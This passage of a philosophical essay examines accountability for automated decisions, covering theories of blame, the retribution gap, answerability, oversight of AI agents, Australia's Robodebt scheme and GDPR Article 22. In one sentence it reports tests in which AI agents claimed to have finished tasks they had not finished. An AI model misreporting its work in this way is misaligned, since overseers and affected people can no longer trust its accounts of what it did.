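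Strawson was writing about human beings, but engineers normally take the objective attitude toward software, which they test, retrain or withdraw. An agency takes a similar attitude toward its own staff if it considers only which penalty will produce the right amount of care, and that is awkward for the deterrence view. Strawson allows that we can look at normal adults this way for a while, to help with policy or to escape the strains of involvement, but he thinks we can't keep it up. When we blame the manager, we treat him as a person whose regard for others matters, and even a wrongdoer might prefer that to being treated as something to be managed.

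Readers disagree about how far Strawson meant to separate blame from its effects. McGeer (2014) calls the position she finds in his lecture "avowedly consequentialist". Strawson's example of the trodden hand is still good evidence that resentment, whatever its benefits, is a response to how someone has treated us, not a prediction of what they will do next.

### What people do by blaming

Later philosophers have tried to say more exactly what blame accomplishes. Miranda Fricker, in Gogoshin's summary, treats blame as communication. The person who blames tries to inspire remorse, "a pained moral perception of the wrong one has done", and so bring the wrongdoer's understanding into line with the victim's. By this standard, a hearing would succeed if the manager came to see his decision about the memo as the claimant sees it.

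Because wrongdoers often refuse to listen, some philosophers describe blame as protest. Altehenger and Menges (2024) draw on two of them in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*. Angela Smith holds that a person who blames puts on record that the victim did not deserve such treatment, and seeks acknowledgement of this from the wrongdoer or other people. Matt Talbert holds that the protest is largely for the protester and her fellow sufferers, and that it makes sense even if it persuades nobody. The claimant could protest in this way even if the manager never read her letter.

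On Tim Scanlon's account, to blame someone is, roughly, to judge that his conduct has impaired your relationship with him and to change your attitudes accordingly, as when you stop confiding in a friend who has betrayed a secret. Scanlon extends this to organisations. After a ferry accident with many casualties, we may suspend the trust we normally place in the ferry company, perhaps by revoking its licence.

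David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas treat blame as a signal. Someone who objects angrily to a colleague's racist joke shows bystanders which norms she is committed to, and shows the victim that he has an ally. Her reaction is useful evidence about her character because such reactions are nearly automatic and therefore hard to fake. People also send these signals when they gossip, so the person being blamed need not be present.

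These accounts explain why blame can be worthwhile even when it deters nobody. But remorse, recognition, trust and solidarity are effects of blame, and if they are the reason for blaming, something else might produce them just as well. Strawson's imagined opponent could also object that they are the wrong sort of basis for blame, as he did about deterrence. Only the appeals to desert and to the demand for goodwill avoid both problems.

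### The retribution gap

John Danaher argues that machines will leave people wanting to punish someone when nobody deserves it. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher 2016), he distinguishes this problem from the gap in compensation that lawyers usually worry about. Strict liability or a social insurance fund can close that gap, but the law can't allocate retributive punishment in the same way, because it is just only if the person punished deserves it. The argument runs as follows:

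1. When people suffer harm, they look for a culpable wrongdoer and want that wrongdoer to suffer for it.
2. As robots take over more activities, they will cause more of the harm that people suffer, even if each robot is safer than the human it replaces.
3. People will therefore want to punish the robots, or those who made them.
4. The robots do not deserve punishment, because they lack the mental and moral capacities that culpability requires.
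5. Their makers will often not deserve it either, because they neither intended the harm nor recklessly risked it.
6. The desire for retribution will then have no appropriate target.

To support the claim about human psychology, Danaher cites evidence that every society practises punishment, and that people in experiments will pay to punish someone who breaks a group's norms. People also tend to punish in proportion to the wrong and to the wrongdoer's blameworthiness, even if they say they favour deterrence. His doubts about the makers build on Matthias's responsibility gap. He adds that large teams build robots, so any remaining blame may be spread too thinly for any member to deserve a punishment that matches the harm.

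Danaher fears that people will satisfy the desire by punishing someone who doesn't deserve it. Companies could also exploit it. In one study he cites, people blamed a delivery robot more when it was more autonomous and less when it explained what it was doing. In another, people held less human-looking robots less responsible. A manufacturer might therefore protect itself by building machines that attract blame. If the law instead punishes nobody, the public may decide that the law is out of touch with justice, stop trusting it and turn to vigilantism. Danaher also sees an opportunity for reformers who want a less retributive legal system. He does not object to the robots themselves.

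Legislators could try to close the gap by making a company's senior managers answer for its robots, as military commanders answer for their troops. Anyone entering the business would know the rule in advance, which makes it fairer. But Danaher cites the case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. The Americans executed him for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. A strict rule may punish people who do not deserve it, but relaxing it may leave the gap open.

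A committed retributivist could deny that there is any gap, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this, but his gap is between what people want and what retributive justice allows, so its size depends on how the public reacts. His own evidence both supports and weakens the case for such a gap. If people punish according to blameworthiness, many of them should lose the desire to punish once they learn that nobody was culpable. The danger is probably greatest when they don't believe this, as might happen if they heard it from the company that built the machine.

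The gap is also narrower for blame than for punishment. Danaher reserves retributive blame for harm that someone intended or caused through recklessness or gross negligence, which excludes ordinary negligence. Suppose the developer's lead engineer carelessly forgot to test the software on irregular wages. By Danaher's standard she doesn't deserve retribution, but a court could correctly find her at fault, and that finding may be all the claimant wants.

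### Resisting the demand, or redirecting it

In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) replies that the desire for retribution is a poor guide to what justice requires. He draws on the philosopher Isaac Wiegman's argument about the evolution of anger. Angry people punish without calculating what good it will do. If this tendency evolved because punishment had useful consequences, people would feel that wrongdoers ought to suffer whether or not their suffering had any value of its own, so the feeling cannot count as evidence for retributivism.

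In Kraaijeveld's main example, a self-driving car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. People in a city near Phoenix later threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. The vans belonged to another company, Waymo, were a different make from Uber's car, and presumably had different backup drivers. Kraaijeveld admits that nobody can be certain the attackers wanted retribution, but if they did, they directed it at parties with no connection to Herzberg's death.

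He thinks people are responsible for controlling such urges. He suggests a technique from research on implicit bias, in which people rehearse a plan until it becomes automatic. The plan here would be "If I hear that a robot has caused harm and can't identify anyone to blame, I will think that retribution is not the right response." His evidence for this technique concerns bias, though, and the technique may not work on an angry crowd. Gogoshin doubts that the debunking argument addresses Danaher's worry at all, presumably because Danaher is concerned with what the public will do, whether or not it is justified.

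Kraaijeveld's debunking argument removes only the support that intuition gave retribution, and he concedes that retribution might have some other justification. The argument also applies equally to retributive feelings about human murderers, so it gives no reason to treat machines as a special case. Strawson's account is less vulnerable to it, because he does not infer from our resentment that suffering is good.

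Peter Königs (2022), whose reply Gogoshin finds more relevant, argues that the law can satisfy the public's desire for justice with sanctions justified purely by their future effects. A court could fine the agency to prevent further wrongful refusals, and the public would see that the law had responded. If this works, satisfying the demand for justice requires only a party that it is useful to sanction, which could be an organisation.

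Whether a fine would satisfy people is an empirical question, and one of Danaher's examples suggests that it might not. After the 2008 financial crisis, there were widespread public calls for individual bankers to be punished, not just for their companies to pay fines. There is also a risk that the law would keep claimants' trust by misleading them, if they accept the fine only because they mistake it for a verdict of guilt.

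### A machine as the target of blame

Another way to meet the demand is to blame the machine itself. Altehenger and Menges consider which functions of blame people could still serve by blaming machines. They mean systems that represent the world, have goals, and act on those representations and goals, and they assume that many existing systems qualify. They ask whether blaming such systems makes sense, which they treat as a separate question from whether the systems are blameworthy. They conclude that we have some reason to blame them, though other reasons may outweigh it.

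Retribution fails as a reason to blame machines, for much the same reason Sparrow gave against punishing weapons. Blame would have to harm its target, and present machines plausibly have no painful experiences. It is also unclear what it would mean for a machine to have interests or a quality of life. A machine may have something like desires, but there is little reason to think that blame would frustrate those desires. Altehenger and Menges don't much regret losing this rationale, since they reject the idea that a guilty party's suffering is good in itself.

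Blame could change a machine's behaviour if the machine could register it. A human supervisor might read people's complaints and adjust the system's priorities, or the system might learn from many examples of blame. Altehenger and Menges see technical difficulties but no obstacle in principle. Such a machine might even respond better than a person, because it would not have weakness of will or start blaming others. However, a plain record of which refusals were wrong would presumably teach it just as much, so it is not clear that blame would add anything.

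Conversation seems harder, because the systems Altehenger and Menges discussed in 2024 could neither explain nor justify their decisions. But people discuss the wrongs of American slaveholders and German Nazis, who are dead and can't take part. Those conversations help the living recognise moral reasons and behave differently. Altehenger and Menges think that a conversation among humans about a self-driving car that puts speed ahead of pedestrians' safety could do the same.

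Blaming a machine can still serve as protest and as a signal, for a similar reason. Pedestrians who condemn the car affirm that their safety matters, whether or not the car understands them. People who overhear them learn something about how they are likely to behave in traffic. If a robot waiter served white customers first, a diner who objected would be showing solidarity with the customers served later, much as she would if the waiter were human.

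People can also have relationships with machines, though more limited ones. On Scanlon's account, something can be party to a relationship if it can make decisions and regularly conform to the relevant standards. Altehenger and Menges imagine a household whose system for planning staff rotas begins to neglect them and search the internet for bargains instead. The users stop relying on it and order a replacement, as an employer might take the task away from a careless butler. Calling this "blame" may stretch the word too far, since people also stop relying on a faulty fuel gauge.

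Altehenger and Menges agree that the risk of letting the real culprit escape can be a reason not to blame the machine. But they argue that sometimes there is no other culprit, and sometimes a victim needs support at once while the culprit is out of reach.

One weakness in their comparison with dead wrongdoers is that a slaveholder, unlike the benefits software, could understand what he was doing to other people when he acted. Protest may therefore make sense even if its target cannot hear it, but still require that the target was once capable of showing regard. If a car puts speed ahead of pedestrians, somebody probably chose that priority or left it in place, and people who condemn the car may really be protesting against that person.

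This objection does not restore the need for a responsible human, because protest, signalling and conversation do not by themselves require a human who was at fault, whether people blame the machine or nobody. A tribunal could declare in public, without blaming anyone, that the claimant had a right to support, that the agency failed to pay it and that losing her flat was an injustice. Even if everyone in the agency had acted reasonably, the declaration would put the wrong on record and express solidarity with her, and other people could discuss what it meant.

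### Apology and repair

Desert still requires identifying the person at fault when there is one, but it does not require that every harm be someone's fault. Similarly, believing that murderers should be punished does not commit anyone to ensuring that there are murderers. Desert therefore gives the agency a reason to find out who ignored the memo and to keep the records that would show it, but not to put a reviewer in front of the software just so that somebody will be at fault when it makes a mistake.

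Apology is harder to do without a human. Strawson says that asking for forgiveness partly means acknowledging that one's conduct showed an attitude others might properly resent, and partly means repudiating that attitude for the future. The manager could do both. He could admit he cared too little about the people whose claims he handled, and the claimant could accept this and give up her resentment, or refuse. The software could print the same words, but on this account it would have no attitude to repudiate. Altehenger and Menges think it unclear whether large language models can ask for forgiveness or receive it.

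Several accounts of blame depend on a wrongdoer who can respond to it. The remorse in Fricker's account requires someone who can feel it. In Scanlon's account, as Gogoshin describes it, restoring a relationship depends on how the wrongdoer takes the blame and tries to make amends. Gogoshin also reports Paulina Sliwa's view that wrongdoing creates new duties, such as the duty to apologise, and that we communicate this by blaming the wrongdoer. An insurance fund can pay money that repairs part of the damage, but it cannot apologise in the manager's place.

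The person who apologises need not have been present when the software marked the claim. The manager showed his lack of regard earlier, when he put the memo aside. The reviewer is badly placed to apologise on his behalf. She can say she is sorry about the flat, but if she read the file as carefully as six minutes allowed, she showed no contempt or indifference to apologise for.

People may sometimes take responsibility for more than they fully controlled. Elinor Mason, another philosopher whom Gogoshin discusses, argues that we can do this for our own biased acts, and that it is valuable within personal relationships. She does not think we have a duty to do so, and she limits it to a person's own actions. An executive could take responsibility in this sense for buying the software and relying on it, even if he had no way of knowing about irregular wages. It is less clear that he could take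 responsibility for the refusal itself, or that a stranger with no personal tie to him would gain much from it.

If a proper inquiry finds that everybody took reasonable care, nobody owes the claimant remorse. She may still want someone to blame, but an agency that blamed someone to satisfy her would give her a false account of how she lost her home.

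## The answerability view: someone must give reasons and be able to change the decision

Even if nobody in the benefits office was at fault, the claimant may want to know why the agency refused her, and to have the refusal reversed if it was wrong. Supporters of the answerability view think the main purpose of accountability is to meet these two demands. Answerability is the duty to give reasons for a decision to the people it affects, whether or not anyone is at fault. The duty comes from the decision-maker's power over those people. Because the agency can stop the claimant's housing support without her agreement, it owes her an account that she can dispute, from somebody who can change the outcome if she is right.

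Trystan Goetze's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2023) gives the example of a loan application. A student who applies in person can ask the adviser for his reasons, point out that he overlooked an offer for students, and complain to his supervisor if the reasons are poor. An automated system takes in only the kinds of information its designers provided for, so if the form has no box for student status, she cannot raise it. Goetze argues that the problem persists even with a very accurate system, because it will still make some errors and somebody has to answer for them.

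Giving reasons and changing a decision are separate abilities, and the claimant needs both. She learns nothing new from an employee who can only read out the software's mark, because it was already in the letter. If a manager restores her support without explaining why, she doesn't know whether she will lose it again next month. Bovens's definition requires the actor to justify his conduct and says he may face consequences, but these need not include a change to the decision.

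### Answering without being at fault

Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), calls a person answerable if others can intelligibly ask for the reasons that justified her conduct. She has to explain what she was trying to do and why it seemed right, not just report what caused an accident, as an eyewitness could. Kiener argues that someone is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this strict moral answerability because she need not have been at fault.

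Kiener's main example, taken from Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver still owes the child's parents an answer. He can answer briefly that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control. Kiener thinks the parents are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know it. A driver who called the death bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him would show contempt for them. Under strict liability, evidence of care makes no difference, but a driver who is strictly answerable can escape blame by showing that he was careful.

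Kiener supports the duty with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason still holds after someone fails to act on it. A father who had reason to take his children to the beach today, and didn't, has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver's duty to protect pedestrians continues after the accident, and answering to the parents is part of the next best thing he can do. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as a proof.

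David Shoemaker, whose account of blame as a signal came up earlier, disagrees. He thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and a careful driver has no judgement to reconsider. The dispute may matter less than it seems, because Shoemaker could agree that the driver ought to speak to the parents and call this decency instead of responsibility. The claimant would presumably be content with an agency that recognised the duty, whatever the agency called it.

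### Too many people to answer

Kiener's conditions apply to many people once a machine is involved. He imagines a self-driving car whose software speeds up when its sensors detect a clear road. Carol, the engineer, designed it with due care, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because he argues that one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too. Testers, compliance officers, interface designers and executives may also have to answer for the crash if they contributed to it. Someone whose faulty backup system was never used does not, because it caused nothing.

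Kiener therefore finds many people responsible, whereas Matthias found nobody responsible. Kiener admits that this creates a dilemma, because victims cannot in practice call everyone to account, but singling out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust.

Part of Kiener's solution is his older proposal that people can take on answerability for a machine's harm by declaring that they do, much as a speaker creates an obligation by making a promise. The victim then has someone who owes her an explanation, and perhaps an apology or a promise of precautions. Kiener does not think anyone can take on blame this way, because volunteering can't make a faultless person blameworthy, and a person at fault is blameworthy already. He also limits the power to take on answerability to people who helped develop or use the system, because a stranger who claimed responsibility might insult the victim or distract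 attention from those who should come forward.

He first proposed this as a way to fill a responsibility gap. If there is an abundance of responsibility instead, a volunteer gives others permission to hold her answerable, so they no longer treat her unjustly by choosing her. If no one volunteers, an agency could make the commitment a condition of a job, so that an executive accepts on appointment that he will answer for the software's refusals. This is fairer than making him accept blame in advance, because he can still show that he took care.

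The dilemma seems less serious for answering than for punishment. Having to give reasons is a fairly light burden, so it is hardly unjust to start with one person and move on to others if her answer points to them. Kiener allows that people with a higher degree of responsibility may be the right ones to approach first. For a wrongful refusal, it is more useful to start with whoever can reverse it. Kiener's conditions for answerability don't include this power, perhaps because no driver can undo a death. The reviewer is answerable under those conditions, since she contributed to the refusal and had a duty to guard against such errors, but she cannot change how the software treats irregular wages.

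### An answer first, and blame only if it fails

AI agents carry out long series of actions on their own, which makes it even harder to involve a person in each decision. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour, drafting replies and declining meetings. She would gain little by delegating if she approved every action, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she might notice a harm too late.

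They propose that she control the agent beforehand by writing a "normative agenda". It sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and the situations in which it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she compares the agent's records with the agenda and revises the agenda. She might discover, for example, that she had never written down how much mentoring students matters to her.

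Suppose the agent ranks supervision requests as routine, and over several weeks its refusals cut a student off from her supervisor. The head of the group saw none of the refusals. Baum and colleagues hold that the head still owes the student an answer, because guarding against this was part of her role. She can justify the refusals if more urgent commitments really did come first, or she can admit that the agenda was wrong but offer an excuse, such as a gap she could not reasonably have noticed. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. The student is owed an answer even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed her requests. If the agenda was sound but the system failed to follow it, the provider must answer.

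This order suits cases where nobody yet knows who was at fault, since an inquiry can begin without accusing anyone. But the head of the group knows that a poor answer exposes her to blame, which gives her a reason to say as little as possible. Baum and colleagues acknowledge another danger, that agendas and inspection records may satisfy regulators without changing anything. They also limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents, and say that it needs further work before it covers an institution. Their account therefore doesn't yet cover the benefits office, where the executive who bought the software, the manager who set the quota and the reviewer who opened the file each hold part of the principal's role.

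### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, hundreds of thousands of people did not get a proper answer about a calculation that any official could have explained in a sentence. The Department of Human Services developed the scheme, and the social services minister proposed it as a budget measure in 2015. According to a summary of the final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, it was meant to recover supposed benefit overpayments going back to 2010–11.

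The scheme compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the recipient supplied no better information, it spread the annual figure evenly over the year. A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claim benefits only in the 13 fortnights when she earns nothing. Her annual income is A$13,000, or an average of A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200, she appears to have been overpaid A$150 each fortnight and to owe A$1,950, when she actually owes nothing. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford explained that the method assumed stable earnings all year. It was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

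A creditor normally has to prove a debt. Under Robodebt the department pointed to a discrepancy and left recipients to disprove the debt, which could mean finding payslips from five or six years earlier. If they could not, the department relied on its average of their income. Recipients had to account for themselves even though the department was the one exercising power.

Officials and ministers had several chances to stop this, the earliest in 2015, when the Cabinet considered the proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that Mark Withnell, an official at Human Services, had intentionally misled colleagues in another department as they prepared the submission. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed the Cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme was legal, as AAP's *Ministers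 taken to task for unlawful robodebt scheme* reported. Morrison called the findings about him wrong and unsubstantiated. Answerability had therefore failed inside government before the first letter went out, because ministers could not demand reasons about a legal problem that others had hidden from them. The incentives were also poor, because the government stood to gain from every debt it recovered, while recipients bore the cost of errors.

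By January 2017 the minister Alan Tudge knew that the scheme was sending inaccurate notices. The Royal Commission found that he made some improvements but would not consider stopping or significantly changing it. It also found that the scheme would probably have ended if his colleague Christian Porter had promptly asked for advice on its legal basis in early 2017. Porter replied that he had acted in good faith on the advice he received. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme that year, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, intentionally misled the inquiry.

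Recipients who appealed sometimes got what the answerability view demands. Tribunal members rejected income averaging in numerous cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* noted, but the scheme continued until 2019. Each ruling helped one person, but the department did not treat the rulings as a reason to stop averaging other people's incomes, so the failure here was one of learning. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims the following year. By then it had wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

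In July 2023 the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Prime Minister Albanese quoted those words in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Commission's 990-page report gave recipients the public account that the department had owed them years earlier.

Findings against individuals took longer. In 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times. SBS News' *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reported that Kathryn Campbell, a former head of Human Services, had failed to ensure that anyone sought legal advice about the scheme. She and another former head, Renée Leon, committed 25 of the breaches. According to the welfare organisation ACOSS, the commissioner could not penalise them because they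 had left the public service. They must, however, disclose the findings if they apply to rejoin it.

The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It considered significant new evidence unlikely, as IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* reported. More than 1,200 people complained. Sorensen's *Mistake or misconduct?* describes how an inspector then found misconduct by the head of the commission, who had taken part in the decision despite a close association with one of the six.

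A deputy led a new investigation, and in March 2026 the commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four, including Morrison. It referred nobody to prosecutors, because it had too little admissible evidence and a criminal court could not use key admissions that witnesses had made to the commission. The public gained an account of events, but much of what the commission learned could not be used to punish anyone. One victim called the decision "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair* (2026). Kiener suggests that people would not need blame if they had a fair system of answerability, though he accepts blame where an inquiry uncovers fault. After Robodebt, at least some victims wanted punishment as well as an explanation.

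### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it, or EU or national law authorises it. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

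The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a token human. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, the benefits agency can't avoid Article 22 by having a reviewer confirm each mark unless her involvement is meaningful and she has the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A mark of "refuse" might also count as an automated decision if reviewers almost always confirm it.

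In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court also held that a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that giving her a complex formula is not enough.

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces it with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically in a wider range of cases, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them put their case, get a human to intervene and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can make regulations about what that phrase covers.

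The British rules thus rely less on restricting automation beforehand and more on access to a person afterwards. That is close to what the answerability view requires, provided that the person has time to look at the case. But neither version of Article 22 requires an organisation to revisit its decisions about everyone else after one successful challenge exposes a general fault. Robodebt continued for years after tribunals had begun to expose such a fault.

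### A machine that explains itself

Software may be able to explain a refusal better than an official can. A reviewer on her seventieth file may not remember why she confirmed the mark, or may think of a reason only when asked. The software could show the claimant that it counted her irregular wages as a second income, and list the documents that would change the result. If it could also read those documents and restore her support within minutes, she would get most of what she wanted, much sooner than from a tribunal.

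Such an explanation would have to be true, and software can write fluently and still be wrong about what it did. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which AI agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. Engineers may be able to fix this. Officials are not always truthful either, as the Ombudsman discovered.

Even a true explanation may fail to justify a decision. The Robodebt system could have accurately shown every recipient that it had divided her annual income by 26. That would not have answered her complaint, which was that the result was no evidence of a debt. Somebody had to defend the rule or abandon it, and software that only applies a rule has no authority to do either. A government could delegate that authority to a machine too, but people could then reasonably ask whoever delegated it to explain why. The objection therefore succeeds where a machine has misapplied a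 sound rule, but not where people dispute the rule itself.

### What an answer costs

An automated system can make another decision in almost no time, but someone has to spend time on each dispute. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* gives the example of the American health insurer Cigna, whose doctors reportedly used a computer system to deny claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, one doctor could deny 3,000 claims an hour. If a tenth of the patients asked for an answer, and each answer took half an hour to prepare, one hour of denials would create 150 hours of work.

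The expense of answering is a good reason to give full answers only on request, but a weaker reason to give none. An hour with each of the 381,000 people in the Robodebt figures, for an official paid A$100 an hour, would have cost about A$38 million, or 5% of what the government wrongfully took from them. One answer can also settle many cases, since an official who admitted that averaging proved nothing would have had grounds to withdraw every debt that rested on it. Full answers are harder to justify when little is at stake, and few people would want an agency to spend an hour explaining a two-dollar parking charge.

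If an agency answers for its decisions only on request, many people won't ask. They may be ill or frightened, or assume that the computer is right. A low number of challenges is therefore poor evidence that the decisions are sound. The agency can partly correct for this by checking a random sample of undisputed cases.

Answerability therefore requires a named person who answers for the system as a whole and can change or stop it, and enough officials to reconsider any decision that someone challenges. It does not require a human for each decision. The officials must also be able to make the named person respond when the same error recurs. A reviewer who confirms eighty marks a day fills neither role. If the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, the agency has to show that it can still answer the people who object. If it cannot, supporters of this view would want it to automate fewer decisions,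 even if the software makes fewer mistakes than officials do.

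## The replacement view: a machine can be corrected without being held accountable

The replacement view holds that the point of accountability is to reduce mistakes. Supporters of answerability might keep officials in charge of housing claims even if software made fewer mistakes, which on this view would defeat that purpose. An agency cannot directly remove an official's habit of misreading payslips. It can only train, praise, threaten or dismiss her, and these may not work. The view therefore treats accountability as a way to influence people whom nobody can change directly, which loses its point once engineers can inspect, retrain or withdraw the decision-maker.

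The biologist Richard Dawkins used the same contrast in Edge's *What Is Your Dangerous Idea?* (2006). He wrote that when a computer malfunctions, we find the fault and fix it. He recalled Basil Fawlty, the hotelier in a British television comedy, who warned his broken-down car, counted to three and then thrashed it with a branch. Dawkins's main subject was people. He thought their brains obeyed the laws of physics as surely as computers do, and he doubted that punishing them made any more sense than thrashing a car. The replacement view relies only on his claim about machines.

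### Surgery and punishment

Masley asks readers to imagine treating people as engineers treat software. When Martha keeps getting one topic wrong, her colleagues surgically rewire her brain. When Andy runs over a squirrel, his employer studies footage from the cameras that record his car day and night, operates on him, and keeps him off the road in the meantime. When a few of a company's 20 million representatives give customers dangerous advice, the company kills all 20 million and replaces them with better ones. Masley thinks this kind of surgery would be deeply evil, though it would work much better than social punishment, which often fails. Engineers do the equivalent to computers all the time, and he sees no reason to want a less effective method for them.

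The moral part of this argument is hard to dispute, at least while machines have no interests that rewriting could harm. The practical part depends on how well people can watch a machine and how reliably they can change it. Masley discusses a cat that a Waymo driverless car killed in San Francisco. He estimates, very roughly, that human drivers kill 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance. Many of those drivers speed away before anyone can read the number plate, whereas a driverless car has its company's name painted on it. He also argues that people who become delusional through strangers' posts online can seldom hold those strangers to account, but OpenAI faces public condemnation when the same happens to a ChatGPT user.

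His explanation of why Waymo will improve its cars is less helpful to the replacement view. He says that even minor bad publicity is likely to cost the company a lot of money, so it has a strong incentive to change. That incentive works because Waymo's managers expect consequences, so even if nobody has to threaten the car, the example still relies on somebody threatening the company.

### Are the benefits of responsibility dependable?

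Even if machines respond better to engineering than to blame, something may be lost when nobody is responsible, though Gogoshin argues that the loss is smaller than it looks. Philosophers mainly credit moral responsibility with making people behave better and getting wrongdoers to repair what they have done. Gogoshin considers neither benefit dependable.

Blame can teach people to avoid blame instead of harm. A driver who keeps to the speed limit only to avoid a fine has not learned to care about pedestrians. Gogoshin also cites work by the philosopher Hanna Pickard suggesting that blame makes it harder for people who misuse drugs to change, and notes that blame can enforce bad norms as well as good ones. As for repair, nobody can demand genuine remorse. A wrongdoer who is poor or in prison may be unable to make amends, and other people then treat that failure as a further wrong.

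Machines have no selfish impulses, so Gogoshin thinks they might follow norms more reliably than people do. Machines cannot correct themselves, but engineers can estimate their error rates, restrict their use accordingly and train them further until the risk is acceptable. The clear danger comes from people who deploy a system too early, or accept its output without question when the stakes are high.

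Gogoshin therefore wants control to be exercised before a system is deployed. Everyone with a legitimate stake should first endorse the system, knowing what it does and how often it fails, and agreeing that its role is necessary and serves the public. In the benefits office, claimants' representatives would learn before the first refusal that the errors fall mostly on people with irregular wages. Gogoshin leaves open who the legitimate stakeholders are. The proposal is also harder to apply if they disagree, and a claimant with irregular wages might well disagree.

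This proposal brings back much of what it was meant to replace. A developer that has to disclose its error rates and win consent must explain and justify its conduct to people who can say no, which comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense. Also, the evidence against blame concerns individuals, so it leaves open whether charging a developer for each wrongful refusal would make it test its software more thoroughly.

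### Reasons to welcome a responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that a responsibility gap can be a good thing. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, imagine a government choosing between officials and an AI system to decide who qualifies for financial aid. Both options are equally accurate and make the same kinds of error, so the same number of people wrongly go without money. If officials decide, some of them will also be responsible for wrongdoing, which is bad for them. Using the AI system avoids this, and Munch and colleagues count that as one reason to automate, which other reasons may outweigh.

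People who are responsible for a wrong can lose their jobs or their peace of mind. Munch and colleagues, following the philosopher Victor Tadros, think that being responsible also makes a person's life go worse, even if nobody ever finds out. They imagine a parent whose daughter Anna is in hospital after a fight with Dora. One of them attacked the other, who defended herself, but the security footage is corrupted and neither can remember what happened. The parent still has reason to hope that Anna wasn't the attacker.

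One objection is that automation also prevents officials from doing good. Munch and colleagues reply that a wrong can weigh more than a right decision. Even if the two weigh the same, say −10 and +10, they add, officials who are right only four times in ten would average 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10, or −2 a decision, while a machine for which nobody is responsible would score 0. But no agency should tolerate such officials. Officials who are right 98% of the time would average +9.6, and the machine would then come out ahead only if a wrong counted more than 49 times as much as a right decision. That weighting may be plausible for a deliberate act of cruelty, but hardly for a slip on a file handled in six minutes, which may not be wrongdoing at all.

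The claimant loses her flat either way, so the officials' clean record doesn't help her. The assumption of equal accuracy may also fail if people who will never be responsible for the software's errors stop looking for them.

Danaher, who had earlier warned about the retribution gap, defends some gaps for a different reason in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher 2022). He calls a choice tragic if two obligations conflict and neither cancels the other, so that the person leaves something morally important undone whatever they decide. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, faces such a choice. People may persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, make the decision and bear the distress, or hand the decision to somebody else, who then bears the distress instead. A machine feels no distress, so delegating to it causes less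 distress overall. Danaher argues that we get this benefit only if we don't trace responsibility back to a person afterwards.

A Jotwell review of the paper gives the example of content moderators, who suffer great psychological harm while protecting the users of online platforms from disturbing material. Their work is a good candidate for automation if a machine does it equally well. But much of their distress presumably comes from what they have to look at, and automation would relieve that even if a manager remained responsible for every decision.

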